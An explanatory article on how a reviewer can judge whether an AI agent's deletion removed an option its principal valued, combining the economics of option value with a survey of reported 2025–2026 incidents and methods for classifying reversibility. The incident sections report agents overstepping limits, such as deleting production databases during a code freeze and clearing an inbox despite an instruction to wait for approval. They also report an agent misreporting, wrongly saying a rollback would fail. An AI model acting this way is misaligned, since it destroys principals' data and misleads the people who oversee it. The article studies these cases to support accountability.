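# Judging, after an AI agent has closed off an option, whether an option nobody had listed mattered

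## Why an option can matter although nobody listed it

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions of its own, such as running commands, moving files or sending messages. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent can finish its task but, along the way, remove an option the principal could have used later, even one the principal never mentioned and perhaps never thought of. A reviewer then has to judge whether the loss mattered. The reviewer may be the principal, the company that runs the agent, an auditor or a court.

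An option is anything the principal could have done or obtained, whether or not they thought of it. An action forecloses an option when it removes the option or makes it much harder to take up. An option is unnamed if it appeared in no instruction, plan or list before the agent acted. Economists have argued since the 1960s about the value of keeping a possibility open. They mostly had parks and forests in mind, so their ideas apply to a folder of files only by analogy.

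In an invented case, a translator whose disk is full asks an agent to free some space, and the agent deletes a 40 GB archive. The archive held 12 GB of cache that software can regenerate, 25 GB of interview recordings and 3 GB of superseded drafts. No instruction mentioned any later use of the archive. Judged by the request alone, the agent did well, because deleting only the cache would have freed less than a third as much space. Whether it also did harm depends on the other 28 GB, the recordings and drafts.

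### Four questions for the reviewer

A finding against the agent requires that the option existed, that it is now closed, that the agent closed it, and that it mattered. Checking these in that order saves work.

Some options seem available but could not have been used. If the recordings were in a format that no available program could open, the translator could not have listened to them anyway, so deleting them did not take away that option.

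Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, so calling the closure of an option "irreversible" conveys little. Recoverability is a more useful notion, meaning how fully the earlier state can be restored, by whom, and with how much money or effort. It comes in degrees. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. A second forest may one day grow there that looks much like the first but has a different ecology. Similarly, a translator may be able to interview the same people again, but the new recordings would serve some purposes and not others.

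To decide whether the agent closed the option, the reviewer compares what happened with the no-action baseline (what would have remained possible if the agent had done nothing). If the translator's own clean-up script would have emptied the same folder that night, the agent made the loss happen a few hours earlier.

A reviewer can use files, logs and disks to investigate whether an option existed, whether it was closed off, and what closed it off. Whether the option mattered depends on the principal, and there may be no record of whether it mattered to them.

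### What silence shows

The request didn't mention the recordings. The translator may not have cared about them, but may also have forgotten that they were in that folder, or thought it too obvious to say that interviews should be kept. Or the translator may have seen no use for them until a publisher queried a quotation six months later.

How much the silence counts depends on how often a person who cared would have spoken up. Suppose the reviewer starts at even odds that the translator cared, and that a translator who did not care would never have mentioned the recordings. If one who cared would have mentioned them one time in ten, silence lowers the probability of caring from 50 per cent to about 47. If one who cared would have mentioned them nine times in ten, it falls to about 9 per cent. The higher rate might apply if the agent had shown the translator a list of folders and asked which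 to keep. The lower rate seems closer to a hurried request to free some space, though experiments would have to measure how often people leave out goals they care about.

Still, the fact that nobody mentioned an option is not evidence that it was valuable. There are countless unmentioned options, and almost any action closes off some of them. A reviewer who counted each of these as a loss would find fault with almost everything an agent did.

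### Preferring the longer menu

The economist David Kreps worked out why a person may reasonably want to keep several things available without knowing which they will want. Deleting the recordings could therefore have deprived the translator of something, even if the translator had no use in mind for them.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied two-stage choices, in which a person picks a set of things now and one thing from that set later. He assumed that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and he allowed the union of two sets to be strictly better than either set alone. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of a diner who must commit today to a menu for a dinner some months away. If she already knows she will want fish, a menu of fish and lamb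 is worth no more to her than fish alone. If she strictly prefers the two-dish menu to either dish alone, no single known taste can explain her preference, and she behaves as if she were unsure what she will want.

Kreps proved that anyone whose preferences over menus are orderly in this way can be treated as scoring a menu x by

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), the maximum being over the dishes b in x.

Here s is a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is how good dish b would be to a person with that taste. For each taste, we take the score of the best dish on the menu, and we add these scores to get the menu's total. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three dishes and three possible tastes, in which each dish scores 2 under a different taste and 1 under the other two. Any single dish then totals 4, any pair 5 and the full menu 6. The diner will eat only one dish, but she cannot say which, so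 she is right to want all three on the menu.

Kreps's theorem derives the tastes in the formula without assuming that the diner could list them. Dekel and colleagues report that Kreps later reinterpreted the result as a model of unforeseen contingencies. They take up that interpretation, in which a person sees some of what is relevant and knows that there may be more she cannot specify. Nehring (1999) likewise traces the wish for flexibility to unforeseen contingencies that a person anticipates in a general way. The translator who keeps old interviews because they might come in handy is in a similar position, and can value the archive yet have nothing to write about it in an instruction.

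In this theory, the same preferences over menus can fit different accounts of future tastes. In the dinner example, changing the scores from 2, 1 and 1 to 2, 1 and 0 still ranks longer menus above shorter ones. So a reviewer may have evidence that a principal liked to keep options open without knowing what they wanted the options for. Dekel and colleagues remove most of this ambiguity by letting people choose among menus of lotteries, but hardly anyone makes such choices about their files.

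A longer menu is not always better, either. For most of their analysis, Dekel and colleagues do not assume that adding options helps, because people sometimes want to bind themselves, avoid a temptation or have less to sort through. A translator who had promised the interviewees to destroy the recordings would have been glad that they were gone.

Some people do not have even a vague sense that they might need something. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) compares the flexibility people want beforehand with the choices they make afterwards, and characterises the case in which a person completely overlooks a taste that she turns out to have. She would show no sign of valuing the option before losing it, but might miss it badly later. These mathematical results about coherent preferences show that a person can value an unlisted option, but not whether this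 translator valued this one.

### The kinds of value at stake

Use value is the simplest kind of value. A recording has use value, for example, when the translator plays it to check a quotation. If the translator was going to do that, the reviewer has an ordinary loss to assess.

Option value is the value of being able to do something later, even if one never does it. The translator may never face a challenge to the translation, but would still pay something to be able to use the tapes to answer one. Weisbrod introduced the idea in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964). He imagined a privately owned park with a unique resource, like the giant trees in Sequoia National Park. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay, but the revenue still doesn't cover the costs, so by the usual reasoning the park should close. Weisbrod objected that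 the owner can't charge people who would pay to keep the option of visiting, including "those who, in fact, will not become consumers".

Economists soon disagreed about whether option value was a separate value. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) traces this dispute. Long argued in 1967 that option value was just consumer's surplus, the amount a buyer would have paid beyond the price, so adding it to expected surplus counts the same benefit twice. Lindsay answered that it resembles an insurance premium, a payment for relief from worry about future supply. Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, kept the concept but found a flaw in the park example, because options to purchase would have no value if the owner could charge everyone their maximum. Later writers narrowed the term to the difference between what people would pay in advance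 and the surplus they can expect on average, which can be negative, according to the OECD chapter. It is safer for a reviewer to estimate what the chance of using the recordings was worth and not add a further sum for "option value" without a separate reason, such as the principal's dislike of risk.

Reiling and Anderson also say that option value is likely to be large when the person is unsure whether they will want the thing, they cannot store it for later, nothing else would do as well, and restarting supply would be very expensive. The cache doesn't meet these conditions because software can rebuild it. The recordings may well meet them, even though recordings are easy to store, because the archive was where they were stored.

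Quasi-option value arises when a decision can be postponed. If the agent had waited a week for the publisher's comments, the translator would have known whether the recordings were still needed. The term goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Henry (1974) developed the same idea independently in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Both papers deal with irreversible choices made before information arrives that might have changed them.

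The OECD chapter works through a forest that its owner can clear now or later. If the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it through both periods yields 320, against 140 for keeping it now and clearing it later. If it turns out to be poor, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it later again yields 140. Take even odds, for simplicity. An owner who must fix the whole plan today expects 190 from keeping the forest for good. An owner who can wait, learn and then choose gets 320 or 140, which averages 230. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value in the sense of Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, who defines it as the value of learning on condition that one preserves today. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in general form as

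E[max{B(keep, θ), B(clear, θ)}] − max{E[B(keep, θ)], E[B(clear, θ)]},

where θ is the fact still to be learnt, B the benefit in the later period and E the average over what θ might be. It can never be negative, because choosing after the news is at least as good on average as choosing before it.

In the same example, the chance to learn more makes clearing today harder to justify. Under the fixed plan, clearing today pays if it brings in at least 50 more in the first period than keeping the forest would. If the owner counts the value of waiting, it has to bring in at least 90 more. That 90 is the 50% chance that the forest turns out to be valuable, multiplied by the 180 that the owner would then have lost by clearing it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes the corresponding amount in its own model as the expected loss in cases where the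 decision-maker would reverse the decision if they could.

According to the OECD chapter, quasi-option value is not part of an asset's total value, so a reviewer should not add it to the worth of the recordings. It bears on whether the agent deleted them too soon. A positive figure does not prove that it did, because Traeger shows that waiting can have some value and still be the worse choice, as it might be if the full disk was about to make the translator miss a deadline. If nobody would have learned anything by waiting, there was nothing to gain from it. There are few measurements of quasi-option value, and they disagree. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, and a survey of 158 people about a lake in Iowa in which the cost of committing early came to more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for cleaner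 water.

Passive-use value is the worth of a thing to somebody who will never use it. The translator may be glad that the voice of an interviewee who has since died survives on tape, even without intending to play it. Reiling and Anderson call this "existence demand" and distinguish it from option demand, which disappears once a person is certain that they will never want the thing. The distinction matters when a principal tells a reviewer, "I would never have opened that folder." If that is true, the principal has lost no use value or option value, but may still have lost passive-use value.

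### Where evidence can come from

The reviewer can hold a structured interview with the principal after the loss (a post-hoc interview). What the principal did or paid before and after the loss, such as buying a backup plan or travelling to record an interview again, can be evidence of what they valued (a revealed preference). The reviewer can also pick random goals other than the assigned task (auxiliary goals) and check how much the deletion lowered the best expected score still attainable on each one (attainable utility). If the principal left little evidence of their own preferences, the known preferences of similar principals, such as other translators who keep interview recordings, can support an estimate.

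## How deletions by coding and computer-use agents were assessed afterward

Since July 2025, individuals and companies have reported that AI agents deleted their databases, project files, photographs and email. Most of them lost things that plainly mattered, such as the database behind a working website, whereas the translator's archive had no stated use. But the cases still show what people measure after an agent deletes something, and those measurements may be most of the evidence a later reviewer has.

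### Databases behind live services

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. Fortune reported that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nothing should have changed. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Those counts come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database.

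When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had destroyed "months of work in seconds". According to PC Gamer, he was on day nine of the project, so "months" was too high unless it included earlier work. The agent also said a rollback would fail, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Fortune's article does not estimate what the records were worth or explain what he couldn't have done without them. A reviewer can't tell from it whether SaaStr could have collected the same details again in a week.

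The owner's account is much fuller in the case of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* traces the deletion to a mix-up over a state file, the record that Terraform, a program for managing cloud systems, keeps of the servers and databases it controls. His new laptop had no state file, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates. While the agent was removing the duplicates, Grigorev gave it an archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the one for the real course platform, and then ran a command that destroys everything listed in the state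 file.

The deletion removed the platform's database, network and servers, along with every automated snapshot that Grigorev could see. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He found out because the site was down. He bought a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He then counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of students' answers.

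That number is an exact count of what AWS restored, but Grigorev gives no count from before the deletion to compare it with. He also mentions that AWS took its nightly snapshot at 2 a.m., and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m. If AWS restored only that snapshot, the restored data lacked anything students submitted in the 21 hours between. He does not discuss this possibility.

He did briefly consider what he stood to lose. While he waited for AWS, he worked out a recovery plan for the data engineering course then in progress, whose students had reached the final modules. For older courses, he wrote, "it would have been a permanent loss". None of the other owners came as close to assessing each part of their loss separately. But he did not consider who might have missed the older work, such as a former student who wanted to show a project to an employer, or a teacher comparing one year's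 answers with the next.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev mentioned a use for the data that he found only after the deletion. His new backup script lets him load real submissions on his own computer and experiment with them. If AWS had not found a snapshot, he would have lost that option too, and it would not have appeared on any list of losses he wrote that night.

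On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder, Jer Crane, said that customers had lost reservations and new signups, and that some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect a car. PocketOS rebuilt bookings from payment and email records until Railway recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

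Crane's description is more useful to a reviewer than a count of rows, because it identifies people who needed the records and why. But the needs he described were all immediate. A rental company might also use old bookings to settle a dispute over a scratched door or to decide how many cars to buy for the summer, and neither article mentions uses like these.

It is unclear how long the harm lasted. An entry in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives a 30-hour outage (OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*), but Crane's announcement came about three days after the deletion. The 30 hours may be the time until the service ran again, with the old records still missing.

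### Project files and a television season

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the files belonged to a collection of software for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer had asked the agent to repair copies of the files and leave the originals alone. One of the eleven repair jobs involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent's clean-up script followed the junctions and deleted the 48,218 working files they led to. The other 7,332 of the 55,550 files it deleted belonged to the test copy.

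The subtraction shows how many files the agent deleted by mistake, but not how many the developer would have opened again. Some may have been market data that a supplier could provide again, and others may have been programs that existed nowhere else. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that the damage extended to the folders where Git, a version-control program, keeps earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of filenames but no longer produce the contents. Somebody could have used that list to sort the files by kind and ask the developer which kinds mattered, but neither article mentions anyone doing so. The whole story rests on one post by a person identified only as Craig, who has since deleted it.

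In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. Its unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edit was gone but blamed "the human factor" and not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, so it's uncertain whether this case belongs with the others. TV4 learned of the loss from Mastiff, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, and has kept the details of its own investigation private.

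After an AI agent reportedly deleted a full season of a TV4 show, Aftonbladet measured the loss in labour. It estimated that several hundred days of work had been lost and that several hundred people would have to help replace it, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reported that TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027.

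If Mastiff could make exactly the same edit again, it would have lost at most time and the cost of redoing the work. But editors starting over will choose some different shots, and may leave out a moment that somebody spotted the first time. The reports don't mention this loss. It may be slight, since viewers never saw the first edit, but the estimate of working days doesn't include it.

### Photographs, email and lecture notes

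Agents have also deleted personal material. Around December 2025, according to Futurism's chronology, Google's Antigravity agent wiped a programmer's drive when it should only have cleared a cache. Tom's Hardware reported that the user then tried a recovery program, but it could not recover any images, video or other media. This account, too, comes only from the user.

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. The agent deleted a folder of photographs she had taken over 15 years. The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* quotes him describing photographs of their children, friends' weddings and travel. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number at over 15,000 photographs. Davidov wrote that he watched tens of thousands of files load from iCloud, where Apple keeps deleted files for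 30 days. The larger figure may include files other than photographs, and neither article gives a final count of the recovered files.

Davidov described the loss by what the pictures showed, which is closer to what mattered than how many there were. But the pictures were his wife's, and both articles quote only him. According to Futurism, he wrote that she forgave him before he knew how to get them back, but her forgiveness doesn't show what they were worth to her.

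The same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent on the OpenClaw platform to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that the inbox was too large for the agent's working memory, so the agent compressed its record of the session and lost her instruction. It then began to clear the inbox, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

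In its own message, the agent reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. An archived email normally stays in the mailbox, so this figure combines messages the researcher could still find with ones she might have lost. The coverage explains how the agent ignored her but not which emails it removed or whether she restored them. The closest the article comes to assessing how much the loss mattered is a stranger's comment that the deletion was "inconvenient" for her but would be much worse for a shop that lost its order database.

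In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reported that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. He had asked it to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and had gone to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the message he found on his return. The agent had found one wrong page reference. Baude restored all the documents from Dropbox, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*. The notes dated from 2023, and he was preparing to use them again, so their age would have been a poor guide to whether he still needed them.

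The table sets out the cases in order of date. "One person" marks an account that nobody else is known to have confirmed.

| Case | What went | Who established the loss | Measure given | What came back | What the coverage did not value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Live database | Lemkin; Replit confirmed the deletion | Over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies; "months of work" | The data, through Lemkin's own efforts | What SaaStr could do with the records |
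| Antigravity user, about December 2025 | Contents of a drive | One person | The whole drive | No images, video or other media | Later uses of the media |
| Davidov family, February 2026 | Photographs | One person | 15 years; over 15,000 pictures | Tens of thousands of files, still loading when he posted | The pictures' worth to his wife |
| Yue, February 2026 | Emails | One person, with screenshots | Hundreds of messages | Unknown | Uses of particular messages |
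| DataTalks.Club, 26 February 2026 | Database, servers and visible snapshots | One person, from AWS's replies to him | 2.5 years of submissions; 1,943,200 rows; 24 hours | The database, from a hidden snapshot | What former students might do with old work |
| PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | Database and backups | Crane; Railway acknowledged the deletion | Nine seconds; 30 hours; missing bookings | Apparently everything | Later uses of old bookings |
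| Reddit developer, September 2026 | Working files and Git history | One person, in a post since deleted | 48,218 files; 103 seconds | Nothing, as far as is known | Which files the developer would have used again |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Finished edit | Mastiff, through TV4, which denies that AI was the cause | Several hundred days of work | Nothing of the edit; the raw footage survived | Anything particular to the first edit |
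| Baude, November 2026 | Syllabus and lecture notes | One person, with a screenshot | One syllabus and a year of notes | Everything | Later uses of the notes |

### What people counted

Most of these figures describe quantity, such as the number of records, files or years. So do the headlines of two cases that Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives the loss in gigabytes, and *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* gives it as a whole directory. Quantity is easy to read off a log, but it can be a poor guide to how much a loss matters. Part of the translator's archive was replaceable cache, whereas a signed contract might take up less than one megabyte.

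Other figures describe time. "Nine seconds" and "103 seconds" are how long the agents took to delete the data, which makes the stories more striking but doesn't affect what the owners lost. Hours of outage do measure a harm, because customers could not use the service during the outage. But losing data that nobody was using at the time adds nothing to those hours. The translator's recordings could be deleted without causing any outage, and so could the homework from DataTalks.Club's older courses if Grigorev had kept it on a separate machine.

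No owner in the table put a price on the lost material itself. The only sum that an owner tied to a recovery was the extra 10 per cent Grigorev paid for AWS support. He was buying faster help with the whole outage, so the sum is at best indirect evidence of what the old submissions were worth. The estimate of several hundred working days for the television season could be converted into money, but that would only give the cost of making another edit.

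Few people asked which future uses had been lost. Grigorev separated the current course from the older ones, and Crane described customers who needed their bookings that day. Otherwise, the owners and reporters mostly discussed how the deletion happened, whether the data could be recovered, and how to prevent another deletion. The omission is understandable where the data came back, because the owner no longer had a loss to value. It is more serious in the case of the Reddit developer, who reported no recovery. Discussion of that case turned to why there had been no proper backup, and the published accounts do not make clear whether the developer lost years of original work or mostly files that were easy to replace.

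The accounts also did not always include the views of the people with the most at stake. The students at DataTalks.Club had written the homework, and Davidov's wife had taken the photographs. Their interests could differ from those of the person who instructed the agent. For example, a student might need an old project for something Grigorev had never heard of.

### Which cases become public

Incident databases record many cases in a common format, but an entry can omit that lost data was later recovered. The OECD's monitor covers both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. It labels the text of both entries as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. According to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data". The entry omits AWS's restoration of the database, which Grigorev described in his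 own post and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*.

The entry for PocketOS also records "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery, and it lists real estate among the industries involved, though the company serves car-rental firms. The text may have been written before Railway recovered the data, which took some days. A researcher who relied on these two entries would count two lasting losses when there appear to have been none. Both entries classify the harm as economic or property harm and as reputational harm. These categories don't distinguish a record that somebody needed the next morning from one that might have become useful in five years.

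The databases and the press also share a bias in which cases reach them. A story spreads further if the agent worked fast, apologised afterwards or embarrassed somebody well known. Baude's post about his lecture notes drew over two million views, according to NDTV, even though he had recovered every document. Tom's Hardware put the deletion in its headline and the recovery in the line below. Lemkin, Davidov, Yue and Baude all had enough professional standing to make their mishaps newsworthy. Reports like *AI Agent deleted all project files in AI Studio after Billing activation*, a post on Google's developer forum, seldom reach a newspaper. In it, a user of Google's AI Studio reported that an agent had wiped every file in a project and that the restore feature did not work.

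Publicity may improve an owner's chances of getting the data back. Railway's chief executive wrote to Crane personally, and Masad responded publicly to Lemkin. An unknown user with the same problem might have waited longer or received no help. If so, well-known cases would end in recovery more often than ordinary ones. Headlines and database entries, however, make the losses look more permanent than they were. A dozen or so cases are too few to show which effect is larger, so they can't be used to estimate how often deleted data is recovered.

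The most important bias for unnamed options is that people report only the losses they notice. Grigorev noticed his because the website stopped working, but nothing stops working when an agent deletes an old folder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents delete 1,000 collections of data, of which 100 are used by live services and 900 are in storage. If half of the live losses and one in a hundred of the stored ones become public, the public record will contain 50 live cases and 9 stored ones. Live services would then make up about 85 per cent of the known cases but only 10 per cent of the deletions. Without the publisher's query, the translator might never have looked for the tapes, and that loss would probably have stayed out of the record too.

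## Establishing what was closed and what could be restored

To find out what a deletion took away, a reviewer has to establish what was there before, what is there now, and what people can no longer do. The reviewer should start by copying the disk or database, because any program still writing to it may overwrite deleted data that is still recoverable.

### Rebuilding the state before and after

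The investigator should next build a timeline of the agent's actions. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of the OpenClaw agent platform, puts tool calls, file operations, network requests and scheduled tasks on one timeline and leaves the agent's reasons for later. Some of these records don't last. By default, OpenClaw may discard its entry for a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) an hour after creating it. An investigator may also find a tool call in the logs that is missing from the session transcript. OpenClaw can keep a scheduled job's transcript in a separate file, so the investigator should look there before concluding that somebody tampered with the session transcript.

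A log entry may also contain too little. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor would know that the agent had used the database but not what it did there. The full text of a command is better evidence but may still not be enough. In the Reddit developer's case, for example, a reviewer who read the clean-up script could hardly have worked out how many files it deleted outside the test copy.

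*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and explains that only comparing the folder before and after a command can show what the command did. The assistant records a fingerprint of each file, and does not accept an unchanged size and modification time as proof that the file is the same. Even a matching fingerprint shows only that the file has not changed since the assistant recorded the fingerprint. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that by default takes a snapshot after each of the agent's commands. A reviewer with those snapshots could trace each missing file to the command that removed it.

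The translator is unlikely to have anything like this. The reviewer would have to piece together the earlier state from a backup program's catalogue, a cloud service's list of synchronised files, old email attachments and copies that colleagues kept. A listing from March doesn't prove that a file still existed in June, and names and sizes don't show that the recordings would play. For each file, the reviewer can note what suggests that it existed, whether a copy survives, and whether anyone has opened that copy, though some answers will be "unknown".

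### From lost files to lost abilities

To get from a list of missing files to a list of closed options, the reviewer has to ask what somebody could have done with each file, what else they would have needed, and whether they could do the same thing another way.

Most options have one or more routes, each a set of things that a person needs together. To play an encrypted recording, the translator needs the recording, the key and a program that can open it. If L is the set of things the agent removed and R₁, …, Rₖ are the routes that worked beforehand, the agent has closed the option when every Rᵢ contains something in L. If at least one route survives, the option is still open, though that route may be slower or more expensive.

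Suppose the translator kept encrypted recordings on a second drive and the agent deleted only the key. Every recording would still be there, but the translator could no longer check a quotation, lend the interviews to an archive or make a radio programme from them. If the translator had another copy of the key in a password manager, the deletion would have closed none of these options.

Suppose the agent deleted a thousand cached images of sound waves, which the audio software redraws whenever it opens a recording. The translator could still do everything they could before, provided the recordings and the software remained. But if the agent also deleted the recordings, a cache of low-quality previews might be the only way left to hear the interviews. The reviewer therefore has to consider all the losses together, because a file that was easy to replace may no longer be once its source is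 gone.

Some substitutes preserve only part of what was lost. A transcript lets the translator check the words but not whether the speaker was joking. Restoration can also come too late, as PocketOS's recovered bookings did for the people who had already arrived to collect their cars.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how well somebody can undo them. The examples in this table are invented.

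| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Listing the files in the archive |
| R1, restorable | Somebody can put back exactly what was there | Moving recordings to a folder from which the translator can move them back |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, gives an acceptable equivalent | Deleting a cache that software can rebuild in an hour |
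| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deleting files that only the cloud host's staff can retrieve |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the consequence | Deleting the only copy |

They set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever restores it must already be able to write it back without help. Nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the publisher heard that the recordings were gone and cancelled the book, finding a backup would bring back the recordings but not the contract.

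The classes are meant for deciding in advance whether an agent may act without asking. They describe what happens if a tool works as requested, and the software that assigns them accepts the stated facts about backups and access without checking them. After a deletion, a reviewer can check those facts.

### Restoring the old state can erase newer work

Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. If nobody had changed the file since, restoring the saved copy worked in all four versions of the test. If a colleague had later changed a different paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged for a person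 to resolve.

They found similar problems with Git. Its usual undo moves a project back by one saved version, or commit. This worked for an ordinary commit, but when a contributor had added a later one, it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file survived on disk. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

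The agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also destroyed the new row. The database then matched its original state, so anyone who checked only for a match would have called the recovery a success. A guard that checked for later changes blocked the deletion and saved the row.

These tests used made-up files on local machines, with two text variants for each Git and SQLite scenario. Waghmare and Sufi chose the tests to check particular claims about undoing, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. They also didn't test edits made while a restoration is running.

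Even so, a reviewer should not assume that restoring a working backup is harmless. By the time the publisher queries a quotation, the translator may have spent six months saving new interviews in the same folder. Restoring the old folder over the current one could destroy them. The translator could instead restore the backup to a separate folder and copy across only what is missing. Similarly, Railway's point-in-time recovery can recreate a database as it was just before somebody deleted a table, and it puts the result in a new service beside the current one.

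### How firmly a reviewer can assign a class

Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a registry that classifies 536 tools agents can use by how hard their actions are to undo. One reviewer considered 150 of the tools and rated 148. The reviewer agreed with the registry on 75 of these, about 51 per cent, and rated 67 as harder to undo than the registry did and six as easier.

Most of the disagreement was about the middle classes. Among the rated tools, the reviewer agreed with the registry's classification for 58 of the 68 at either extreme, R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. The reviewer agreed with just one of the registry's 31 "restorable" classifications. The reviewer's and the registry's classifications were sometimes based on different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have noticed the change.

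But the check was not independent, because the reviewer, Sufi, was a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. Some of the AI's suggestions contained mistakes. Waghmare and Sufi say that the match rate neither measures the registry's accuracy nor shows the classes to be invalid. The rate does suggest that a rating of "R1" or "R3" means little on its own, and that a reviewer should write down who would do the restoring, from which copy and by what steps.

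The same action may also fall into different classes on different computers. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari did not. The set-ups differed in other ways, so Safari itself may not have been the cause.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes to study what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working. An "idempotent" action leaves the outside world unchanged, a reversible one has an exact inverse, a compensable one can be followed by another step that leads to an acceptable result, and an irreversible one has no practical remedy. There is no separate class for recovery that depends on somebody else, so a file that only a cloud host can retrieve might count as compensable or irreversible, depending on how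 practical it is to retrieve. R3 is useful to a reviewer because it draws attention to that other person. Zhai and colleagues tested their method with simulated tools and did not try to recover real data.

Their first class, idempotent actions, also needs care because they define it in two ways. The formal definition covers any action that has the same effect when done twice as when done once. Deleting a file meets this definition, since a second deletion changes nothing more, but the first deletion does change the world. Their verbal definition is safer because it requires that the action change nothing.

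Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, search for a series of steps that would undo an action before the agent takes it. The system looks up each tool in a hand-written list of which actions reverse or compensate for which others. It scores each step u from 0 to 1 and gives the whole series π the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), the minimum being over the steps u in π.

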